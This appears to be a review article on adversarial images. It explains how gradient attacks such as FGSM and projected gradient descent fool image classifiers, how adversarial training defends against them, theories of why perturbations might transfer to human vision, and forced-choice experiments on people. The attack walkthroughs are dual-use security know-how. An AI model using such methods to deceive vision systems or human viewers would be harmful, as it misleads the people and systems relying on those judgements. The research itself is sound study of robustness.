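# Adversarial Images and Human Perception: Evidence from Cognitive Science and Neuroscience

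## Adversarial images and what it would mean for one to affect a person

An adversarial image is a picture that an algorithm has altered so that a neural network misreads it. The changes to its pixels, called the adversarial perturbation, are often too small to notice. For example, an altered photograph of a vase still looks like a vase to a person, but the network labels it a cat. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after producing one from every image they tried on every network they studied.

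Researchers at first assumed that adversarial images did not affect people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) noted in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that nobody had tested this thoroughly, and set out to do so. Later experiments found that even tiny perturbations make people slightly more likely to choose the network's wrong answer. In January 2024, Google DeepMind presented that finding as relevant to AI safety. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) suggested in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that human susceptibility could help measure how closely a vision model matches human vision, and that a closer match could make models more robust. They also called for research on how such technologies affect people as well as machines.

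### From pixels to category probabilities

A computer stores a colour photograph as a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, which give the intensity of red, green and blue from 0 to 255, though many papers rescale them to run from 0 to 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for classifiers, therefore contains 150,528 numbers. An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns a probability for each category in a fixed set, such as the thousand categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

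The numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear operation to them, for instance replacing negative values with zero. The last layer produces a score $z_c$ for each category $c$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network learns its weights through training. For each labelled photograph, the training algorithm computes a loss, usually $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct label $y$. The loss is large when this probability is low. The algorithm then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many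 repetitions, the network classifies most new photographs correctly.

### How an algorithm finds a perturbation

An attacker can apply the same calculus to the pixels by holding the weights fixed, computing the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and moving the pixels in the direction that raises the loss. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) did this in a single step with the fast gradient sign method, which raises or lowers every pixel value by the same small amount $\epsilon$, according to the sign of its gradient.

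The standard method today, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, lightly adapted, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\theta$ represents the network's weights, $L$ is the loss, $y$ is the correct label and $\alpha$ is the step size. If a step moves the image further from the original than the pixel budget $\epsilon$ allows, the projection $\Pi$ clips it back to the limit. The algorithm then computes a new gradient and repeats.

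Suppose a toy classifier distinguishes cats from dogs in images of four grey pixels. Its score is $z = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3 - 2x_4$, and the probability of "cat" is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The original picture is a cat. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, each pixel can change by at most 0.05 (the budget), and the step size is 0.02. The attack raises the loss by lowering the cat score, so it darkens pixels with positive weights and lightens pixels with negative weights.

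| Step | Pixel values | Score $z$ | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70, 0.30, 0.50, 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.68, 0.32, 0.48, 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.66, 0.34, 0.46, 0.44 | −0.12 | 0.47 |
| 3, after clipping | 0.65, 0.35, 0.45, 0.45 | −0.20 | 0.45 |

The third step would have put each pixel 0.06 from its starting value, so the projection pulls it back to 0.05. By then the answer has changed to "dog". (In this linear example the gradient keeps the same signs throughout, and one large step would have done as well. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, which is why the repetition helps.)

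Four pixels give a small effect, and the toy cat was already a borderline case. Real images have far more pixels, and the contributions add up. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a linear classifier has $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, its score can shift by $\epsilon m n$ even though no input moves by more than $\epsilon$. The toy score moved by 0.05 × 2 × 4 = 0.4; with 400 pixels and the same average weight size, it would move by 40. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by a quarter of the full range, which left the digits legible to people.

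Random changes of the same size do much less harm, because their effects mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and a network still got 51% right. Optimised distortions about one sixteenth as strong caused the networks they targeted to get every image wrong.

An untargeted attack of this kind pushes the network away from the correct category, whichever category it outputs instead. A targeted attack pushes it towards a wrong category chosen in advance. To do this, the algorithm replaces $y$ with the target label and reverses the sign of the step, so that the loss for that label falls.

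### Measuring the size of a change

Papers state the limit on pixel changes in one of two ways, and the resulting numbers are not directly comparable. The L-infinity norm of a perturbation $\delta$ is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. A limit of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale means that no red, green or blue value changes by more than 2 levels, though all of them may change. The L2 norm is the total length of the perturbation, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, so the same limit allows small changes across the whole image or larger changes in a few places.

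Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, give reference points for L2 distances between 224-by-224 colour images with values from 0 to 1. The greatest possible distance is about 388, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. They estimated that random perturbations up to a length of 30 leave human object recognition intact. Changing every value in such an image by 2 levels out of 255 gives an L2 length of about 3; a change of 16 levels gives about 24, and 32 levels about 49. A perturbation of length 30 changes each value by roughly 20 levels if spread evenly, and is enough to turn a 17-by-17-pixel patch from black to white if concentrated there.

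So neither norm measures what a person would notice, and two perturbations of equal norm can differ greatly in how visible they are. Both norms are used because they are convenient for optimisation.

### Transfer

The algorithm needs the network's weights to compute the gradient. A test on the same network that supplied the gradients is a white-box test. In a black-box test, the attacker has no access to the target's internals and has to rely on querying it or on transfer, which is the effect of a perturbation on a system other than the one used to design it. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) adds an intermediate case, the grey-box test, in which the attacker knows something about the target, such as its architecture, but not its weights.

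The earliest work on adversarial images found that they can transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits until one small network misclassified all of them, and a second network of a different size then misclassified 20% of the same images. Random noise stronger than the perturbation caused no errors in the second network. Perturbations also transferred to networks trained on entirely separate sets of images. Designing a perturbation against several networks at once makes transfer more likely.

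Researchers design the perturbation on a network, called the guide model, because nobody can compute a gradient through a brain, and human answers vary from one trial to the next and depend on what came before. Every experiment on people therefore tests whether a perturbation transfers from the guide model to human vision. Elsayed and colleagues used ten networks together as their guide and put a filter in front of each that blurred the image toward its edges, roughly as the eye does. A null result is hard to interpret because it may mean that people resist perturbations of that size, or only that the guide model produced a perturbation in a direction that does not matter to human vision.

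### Adversarial training

The most widely used defence is to train the network on perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most for each training image. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on those worst cases. In practice, the algorithm takes a batch of photographs, runs a few steps of projected gradient descent on each, keeps the original labels, and updates the weights. It then repeats the process on the next batch, computing new perturbations against the updated network.

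The inner problem can't be solved exactly for a deep network, so the procedure depends on projected gradient descent getting close to the worst case. Mądry and colleagues tested this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would do little better. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their networks still classified more than 89% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 46% of the small colour photographs in the standard CIFAR10 set. It therefore takes a larger change to the image to alter an adversarially trained network's answer. Gaziv and colleagues trained versions with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10 and compared them as guide models with a standard network, which had no adversarial training.

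### The ventral stream and its artificial models

In humans and other primates, object recognition depends on a chain of brain areas called the ventral stream. The optic nerve carries signals from the retina through a relay deep in the brain to the primary visual cortex (V1), at the back of the head. Activity then passes through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons in V1 respond to simple features, such as an edge at a particular angle in a small part of the visual field. In IT, the pattern of activity across many neurons indicates what the object is, largely regardless of its position, size or pose.

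DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, describe object recognition as untangling patterns of neural activity. At the retina, the patterns that a car produces from different angles and distances are intermixed with those of other objects. In the inferior temporal cortex (IT), they are far enough apart that a weighted sum of neural responses and a threshold can separate cars from other objects. People can respond to a briefly shown picture in about 350 milliseconds, and subtracting the time it takes to move a hand leaves less than 200 milliseconds for visual processing. The causal evidence for IT's role comes mostly from monkeys. Damage to IT can impair their ability to tell complex objects apart, although some studies found no deficit. Artificially activating IT neurons biases what a monkey reports seeing. The human counterpart of IT probably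 lies in and around the lateral occipital cortex.

Classifiers resemble this system in outline, processing local features first and categories last, but the stronger reason to use them as models is that they predict neural activity. In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) recorded from 168 sites in monkey IT while the animals viewed 5,760 images, then compared the responses with the outputs of thousands of candidate networks. The better a network was at categorising objects, the better a weighted combination of its outputs predicted the neurons' responses. Their best network, which they had optimised for categorisation and not for matching neural data, accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT (the variation that remains after allowing for noise in the recordings), nearly twice the figure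 for the best earlier model. Its middle layers also predicted responses in V4.

About half of the explainable variance remained unexplained, and the behavioural match is weaker still. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) reviewed a comparison of 52 networks with 90 people. They reported that even the best networks agreed with people about which images were hard only about half as well as people agreed with one another, and judged the networks promising but not yet adequate as models of human object recognition. Most of these classifiers also differ from the visual cortex in structure, because they pass signals in one direction only, while the cortex has abundant feedback connections.

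Adversarial images are relevant to this dispute because, if a network is a good model of the ventral stream, a perturbation that changes the network's answer should also change a person's. When it does not, the network has failed as a model in at least that respect.

### What would count as an adversarial image for a person

Many definitions of an adversarial image require that it leave human judgement unchanged or that the alteration be imperceptible. Under either condition, no image could be adversarial for a human. Elsayed and colleagues rejected both conditions and required only that somebody had designed the image to cause a mistake. They counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the label that people gave to the unaltered photograph.

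Wichmann and Geirhos set a much stricter standard by applying the machine-learning definition to people unchanged. The definition starts with any image that the observer classifies correctly. An untargeted adversarial image adds a perturbation, within a small budget, that makes the observer give a different answer. A targeted one makes the observer give any answer the attacker chose in advance. In their example, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.01, about 2.5 levels out of 255, can make a standard network label a photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or a crocodile. They conjecture that no perturbation of that size will make a person see a crocodile. They say they would change their minds if one did so in a forced choice (a task with a fixed set of answers, one of which the participant must pick) between "banana" and "crocodile", with the image at the centre of gaze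 for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds.

The demand for arbitrary images excludes several things that people have called adversarial:

- Hard images are ordinary photographs on which errors are likely. Nobody has to perturb them, and mistakes on them are a normal part of seeing.
- Ambiguous images, such as the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, support two readings because of how someone composed them. An adversarial attack works on pictures that have only one sensible reading.
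- Visual illusions depend on particular arrangements, like the notched discs that make a triangle appear in the Kanizsa figure. No known illusion offers a recipe for altering any photograph one likes. An adversarial image that worked on people might count as a new kind of illusion, but the reverse does not follow.

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes less firmly between human illusions and machine errors. It treats them as closely related because both often arise when an input differs from what the system normally encounters. That may be right about their causes, but it does not establish the generality that Wichmann and Geirhos require.

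The two definitions differ greatly in practice. Elsayed and colleagues allowed changes of 32 levels out of 255, more than twelve times the budget in the banana example, and showed the images for 63 or 71 milliseconds. An experiment can satisfy their definition without providing evidence for or against the crocodile conjecture, which explains much of the disagreement over whether human adversarial images exist.

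A larger budget also makes it harder to say what counts as a mistake. If a photograph of a crocodile replaced the bananas entirely, anyone who answered "crocodile" would be right. Somewhere between a change of 2 levels and a full replacement, the picture becomes one of something other than bananas. Elsayed and colleagues dealt with this by keeping their perturbations small enough that people with unlimited time generally still gave the original label, which could then be used to judge answers given after a brief view. If people with unlimited time also report the new object, their answers can't show that the brief answers were wrong, though it is still remarkable how little the pixels had to change.

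### Four ways an image could affect someone

"Affecting a person" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest effect is that the person notices a change. At 32 levels, people can see the perturbation on the screen, as texture or odd shading, and still have no doubt that they are looking at a cat. The other effects can occur without the person noticing a change. In the DeepMind experiments, participants typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily between two nearly identical pictures.

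A person may also make more errors. An increase in errors is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because ordinary blur or noise would lower accuracy too. To control for this, Elsayed and colleagues turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped version has the same strength and nearly the same statistics, but it no longer lines up with the image, and it changed the answers of their test networks less than 1.5% of the time. If people make more errors with the original perturbation than with the flipped one, this suggests that the specific pattern matters. The evidence is still not conclusive, because, as Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, a perturbation that lines up with the photograph could simply cover the parts that people rely on.

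Bias towards the network's wrong answer is a more specific effect, and measuring it requires a task that participants can't settle by recognising the true category. One method is to offer only wrong answers. For example, researchers can show an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and ask participants to choose between "cat" and "dog". Another is to show two versions of the same vase, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and ask which looks more like a cat. If the perturbations had no effect on people, participants would make the choice that matches the perturbation 50% of the time on average. The perceptual bias is the excess over 50%. Veerabadran and colleagues describe the photograph's real content as the predominant signal and the perturbation as a subordinate one. The subordinate signal can decide a network's answer, but it may shift a person's choice only when the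 predominant signal doesn't help. Participants could show this bias even if they all saw a vase throughout.

The strongest effect is seeing a different object, as when someone looks at an altered photograph of a dog and reports a crab. To show this effect, an experiment has to offer the correct answer, and the participant has to pass it over. A participant who can't make out anything will pick the target half the time by guessing between two options, but only about 11% of the time with the nine animal categories that Gaziv and colleagues offered. A forced choice still leaves some doubt about what the person saw, because someone who sees a vaguely crab-like dog must pick one label, and someone who sees something not on the list cannot report it.

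## Theories of why people might share the vulnerability

Veerabadran and colleagues point out that people make mistakes and so may inevitably have adversarial images of their own, but that these need not be the ones that fool neural networks. To have an adversarial image, a person only needs to be sensitive to some small change to some photograph. People share one with a network only if a change computed on the network moves their answer the same way.

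Experiments with a guide model mainly test whether people share the model's vulnerability. A positive result supports that claim and also the claim that people have adversarial images at all, but a null result leaves open whether people have adversarial images of their own. Researchers devised most of the theories below to explain neural networks, and some apply to people much better than others.

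### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed the way networks add up their inputs. Consider a colour photograph with 150,528 values and a linear classifier whose weights all have size 0.01, some positive and some negative. If an attacker shifts every value by 2/255 in the direction that lowers the "cat" score, the score falls by

$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \frac{2}{255} \approx 11.8$$

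If the shifts have the same size but random signs, the typical change is $0.01 \times \frac{2}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.03$. If a classifier initially assigned "cat" a probability of 99%, that probability would fall below 0.1% after the aligned change and stay at 99% after the random one.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are nearly linear because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. When they moved an image of a handwritten 4 along the direction of attack, the network's scores changed in almost straight lines, and the wrong answers covered a wide range instead of isolated pockets. A perturbation therefore only has to point in roughly the right direction to cause an error. They also tested a radial basis function network, which is far from linear and gives confident answers only near stored templates. It misclassified 55.4% of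 the perturbed digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 79.3% for a linear classifier.

Human vision has enough inputs for sums like these. According to *Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples* (Kim, Rego and colleagues, 2020), about 150 million light-sensitive cells in the retina feed 1.5 million output cells. It is less clear whether the brain adds these signals linearly. Neurons in the primary visual cortex suppress their neighbours and receive feedback from later areas, so they are not simple linear detectors. But almost any smooth response is close to linear over a small enough range. The theory could therefore still apply to people, depending on whether a change of 2 levels falls within that range and how much weight the brain gives to such fine detail.

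Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that perturbations transfer because networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights. When their deep network and a linear classifier both misread a perturbed digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. People learn from different experience and for other purposes. If a person's weights had no relation to the network's, the perturbation would act on that person like random noise and shift the score in the example by about 0.03. If the two sets of weights had the same sign for 55% of the values instead of 50%, the perturbation would shift the person's score by about 1.2, which is nearly forty times the effect of noise and a tenth of the effect on the network. So if human vision and networks overlap a little, the linear account predicts that the perturbation will have a weak effect on people, in the same direction as its effect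 on the network.

### Errors under random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that classifiers' unsurprising mistakes on noisy images imply that they also make mistakes on images much closer to the original photograph.

Suppose that random noise changes each pixel value independently, following a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the classifier gets a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies wrong. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. An error occurs when it exceeds the distance $d$ to the boundary, so

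$$d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$, the normal quantile function, converts the accuracy into a number of standard deviations. With noise of 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale and 1% errors, $d$ is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The noise itself has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which is about 39 for 150,528 values. The nearest error is therefore some 170 times closer to the photograph than a typical noisy copy is. An attacker could cover that distance by changing about 3,500 of the values by one level out of 255.

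Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the distance to the nearest error that projected gradient descent could find, using several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The two were close for most images. One network occasionally mistook a photograph of a panda for a poodle when noise was added. The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the prediction, and its errors were farther away than a flat boundary would imply.

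The argument depends heavily on the boundary being flat. For boundaries of any other shape, Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which guarantees that at least half of the *noisy copies* lie within the same distance, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$, of an error. It puts no limit on how far the clean photograph is from an error. For example, an observer might recognise the object under any noise shorter than 38.96 and fail whenever the noise is longer. The noise lengths cluster so tightly around 38.8 that this observer errs about 1% of the time, and a typical noisy copy is only 0.16 from an error, while the clean photograph is 38.96 from the nearest one.

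A real network can also resist small perturbations yet do worse than a standard network under heavy noise. Ford and colleagues found that the adversarially trained digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues classified 78.2% of images correctly under heavy noise, compared with 96.9% for a standard network. The adversarially trained classifier seems to have learned to push each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but does not help with large ones.

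More general theorems have a similar gap. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises results showing that however you divide a high-dimensional sphere, ball or cube into a few sizeable categories, most points lie close to a different category. Photographs don't fill a cube evenly, though, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, treats such results as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robust vision is impossible. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026), attacks needed smaller distortions as image resolution rose, even though the images of each class were concentrated in small regions, which should make robustness achievable in principle. So high-dimensional geometry may not be the whole explanation.

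The noise argument is also hard to apply to people because their errors may not be tied to particular images. Somebody who mislabels 1% of noisy photographs may have blinked or pressed the wrong key. People's answers also vary when the image stays the same, so the errors might come from variation inside the observer, and there may be no image that the person reliably misreads. A researcher would first have to show that people repeatedly fail on the same noisy pictures. The theorem would then hold for people as it does for networks, since it assumes nothing about how the classifier works, but only for noisy photographs. Extending it to clean ones would require evidence that the human boundary is roughly flat.

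Even then, the argument would show only that people have adversarial images. It gives no reason to expect the nearest human error to lie in the same direction as a network's.

### Predictive features that people may not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer such a reason, at least for networks. They argue that photographs contain patterns that really do predict the category but that a small perturbation can reverse. In their framework, a feature $f$ turns an image $x$ into a number. With two categories, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, the feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is robust if it still agrees after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation in the budget:

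$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Ordinary training rewards a network for using anything useful, whether or not it is robust.

To show that real photographs contain useful but non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They chose a target category for each photograph, added a small perturbation that made a standard network assign it to that category, and relabelled it to match. A picture that still looked like a dog might therefore be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

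| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, target chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target fixed by the true category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence because every dog gets the same wrong label in training, so a network that learned what dogs visibly look like would get the test photographs wrong. The correct answers must come from patterns in the perturbations.

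On this account, adversarial images transfer between networks because separate networks find the same non-robust features in the data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The original network's perturbations most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures.

Two replies narrowed the claim. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributed at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the random-target version to faint traces of robust features that the attack had added. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, changed the attack so that it fooled one network while ten similar networks kept giving the right answer. The resulting perturbations fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack. Networks trained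 on the relabelled images learned almost nothing about the true categories. So some adversarial images exploit quirks of one network. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, said they had never claimed otherwise, and argued that the failure to transfer strengthened the link between transfer and shared features.

The implications for people depend on whether human vision uses any of these features. Ilyas and colleagues describe them as incomprehensible to humans. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests this may be because the eye cannot resolve them or because people cannot grasp fine patterns that spread across a whole picture. If people don't use the features at all, a network's perturbations should not sway them, though people may still have adversarial images of their own.

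The rival view is that people use some of the same features but give them little weight compared with obvious cues such as shape. Veerabadran and colleagues favour a version of this, attributing the bias in their participants to subtle statistics of natural images that influence both people and networks. The relabelling experiment involved no human participants, so it can't establish which view is right. But it makes the rival view more plausible by showing that the patterns carry real information, which a visual system that developed among natural scenes could have picked up.

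### Filtering before recognition

Kim and colleagues proposed that most perturbations never reach the cortex, because the retina samples the image over space and time, responds with some randomness, and compresses the result. They expect the cortex to remove any part that gets through by reconstructing the scene from a small number of familiar patterns, a scheme called sparse coding.

They tested the idea in a simulation. A standard network classified 56.0% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 9.5% after an attack altered them. When the altered pictures first passed through a simulated retina and a sparse-coding model of the early visual cortex, accuracy rose to 35.4%. Total variation minimisation, a standard noise-smoothing method, raised it to 25.3% at best. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) found that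 a filter modelled on the electrical connections between retinal cells also protected networks.

The simulation by Kim and colleagues supports a weaker conclusion than the one they drew. The score for unaltered photographs was 48.8% after the same processing, so the attack still lowered it by about 13 points. The attack was also aimed at a network without the simulated retina, and an attacker who knew about the retina might have found a perturbation that passed through it. Ford and colleagues list several image-cleaning defences, including JPEG compression and total variation minimisation, that looked effective until researchers showed that these defences had only made errors harder for the attack to find.

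If blurring in the eye were the main obstacle to fooling people, perturbations that can survive blur should work better. Veerabadran and colleagues added a layer that imitates retinal blur to their guide models and could not detect a reliably strong increase in human bias. Even tiny perturbations sway people slightly, so the eye can't filter out everything. Filtering may well explain why people share so few of the networks' adversarial images, but it does not rule out human ones, because a change that gets past the eye could still mislead later visual areas.

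### Crowded features and oversized categories

More recent theories look at how networks store what they have learned. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in its activity and letting the directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it works as long as few features are present at once. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains how an attack can exploit it. Suppose the direction for "cat" overlaps by 0.05 with those of 400 other features. In an ordinary photograph only a few of these are active, and the network can learn a threshold that suppresses the stray signal. An attacker who raises all 400 by 0.05 produces a stray signal of 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, as if the cat feature were fully present. The linear account uses the same arithmetic, with pixels in place of features.

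In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the vulnerability of small networks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extended the work to vision transformers, a common type of image network. It concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but has not been shown to be necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, regards the evidence from full-size networks as less direct because it consists of correlations with stand-in measures rather than attacks traced through identified features.

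Whether this explanation applies to people depends largely on how crowded the brain's codes are. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that the primary visual cortex of macaques has about 50 output fibres for each input fibre, which suggests plenty of room at that stage but is little evidence about later ones. If human codes overlap, people should have adversarial images, but the same images would fool networks only if both pack their features similarly. That is conceivable, because in the 2025 experiments the packing depended on which features tended to occur together in the data.

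Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured the size of a network's categories, treating each category as the set of all images that the network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network was confident, then estimated how many directions the samples varied in. Their main measure was the participation ratio, $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and the number of pixel values in an image if the variation is equal in all directions.

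For a standard ImageNet network, the set of images it assigned to a single category varied in more than 130,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, while photographs of a single category varied in about 20. A set that extends in so many directions passes close to almost every image, so a small change to a picture of a dog is enough to make the network classify it as a cat. Across 18 networks, those whose sets varied in fewer directions were more robust.

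Salvatore and colleagues treat the figure of 20 as the size of the human category, but it comes from natural photographs, not from tests on people. People also recognise cats in line drawings and through heavy noise. If someone could run the same search on a person, starting from noise and stopping when the person confidently reported a cat, the resulting images would presumably vary in far more than 20 directions. The theory implies that people have few adversarial images only if human categories are as compact as Salvatore and colleagues assume.

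### Predictions for experiments on people

The theories lead to different expectations about which perturbations should affect people, and when.

| Theory | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Linear sums | The bias grows steadily with the pixel budget, with no threshold, and random changes of the same size do almost nothing |
| Errors in noise | People who repeatedly misread the same noisy images are vulnerable to smaller perturbations, if those are tailored to them |
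| Features people don't use | A network's perturbation has no more effect than a flipped copy of it |
| Features people use weakly | Perturbations that transfer between many networks push people towards the target category, and those that fool a single network do not |
| Filtering | Perturbations designed through an accurate model of the eye have a larger effect |
| Superposition | The categories that networks confuse most easily under attack are also the ones people confuse |
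| Category size | Guide models with more compact categories, such as adversarially trained ones, produce perturbations that affect people more |

Several of these theories could be true together. A small bias in people's judgments toward the network's answer would fit both the linear account and the account based on weakly used features. Researchers could use Nakkiran's method to separate weakly used features from a general sensitivity to altered pixels. They could make two perturbations of equal size that fool the same network, only one of which transfers to other networks, and compare their effects on people.

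To test whether some adversarial images fool people but no network, an experimenter would have to search for them without using a model as a guide. The experimenter would show someone many slightly different versions of a photograph, keep the changes that shifted the person's answers, and build on them. Because there are 150,528 values to vary and a person's answers differ from trial to trial, the search could take too many trials to be practical. Finding nothing would therefore be weak evidence that no such images exist.

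## Forced-choice experiments with subtly altered photographs

Two studies by overlapping teams, mostly at Google, provide the main evidence that small changes designed to make a neural network misclassify a photograph can also sway people. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues showed each picture for less than a tenth of a second and changed each pixel by at most 32 levels out of 255. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues let people look for as long as they liked and used limits as small as 2 levels.

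### Brief displays with a budget of 32

The ten networks that Elsayed and colleagues used as their guide were all ImageNet classifiers, with six different architectures among them. The attack raised their combined probability for the target category $y$ in image $X$:

$$P_{\text{ens}}(y \mid X) \propto \exp\Big(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \log P_k(y \mid X)\Big)$$

Here $P_k$ is the probability that network $k$ gives the target. Because this is a geometric mean, a network that gives the target almost no probability lowers the combined figure more than it would in an ordinary average. The team set the amount of blur in front of each network from measurements of macaque vision and from the size and distance of the screen, so that the attack could not rely on detail that participants would miss.

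ImageNet has categories that many people can't name, such as the Chesapeake Bay retriever, so the team merged its labels into six familiar ones and paired them: cats with dogs (pets), spiders with snakes (hazard), and broccoli with cabbage (vegetables). They removed photographs whose subject could be guessed from colour alone. For example, nearly all the pet pictures with large green lawns showed dogs.

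Each of the 38 participants sat 61 cm from a screen and looked at a cross in the middle. A picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. These patterns act as a mask, which cuts short the brain's processing of the picture after it disappears. The participant then had just over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

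Elsayed and colleagues used such short displays for two reasons. People make some mistakes on even unaltered pictures when they are shown briefly, so a small change in accuracy is easier to measure. A brief, masked display also leaves the brain little time to use its feedback connections, which should make its processing more like that of a network that passes signals in only one direction.

Some pictures were unaltered, some had a perturbation towards the other category in the pair, and some had the same perturbation turned upside down. In the "false" condition, the picture showed something from neither category, such as an aeroplane, so both buttons were wrong. These pictures had a perturbation of 40 levels towards one of the two categories.

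The false condition provides the best evidence that the perturbations biased people towards the target. Elsayed and colleagues found that participants chose the target significantly more than half the time in all three groups, most often with spiders and snakes and least often with broccoli and cabbage. If a perturbation only made the picture of the aeroplane less clear, people would have no reason to prefer "dog" to "cat". Participants also answered fastest in the group with the largest bias and slowest in the group with the smallest, which the team interpreted as a sign that people were more confident when the perturbation worked. Their correlation of −1 between response time and bias is based on only three group averages, although they saw the same tendency within groups. The differences between groups may also arise simply because people respond faster to spiders and snakes.

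Elsayed and colleagues found that when the correct answer was available, the perturbations caused more errors than the upside-down controls did. Accuracy was lower on the perturbed pictures for 22 of 35 people in the pets group, 16 of 24 in the hazard group and 23 of 32 in the vegetables group. Veerabadran and colleagues, who reported the same data as their Experiment 1, put the average increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points. The perturbed pictures had a far greater effect on two networks that had not been used to design them. Those networks classified at least 96% of the unaltered photographs correctly but only 6% to 17% of the perturbed ones, even though one network had received adversarial training.

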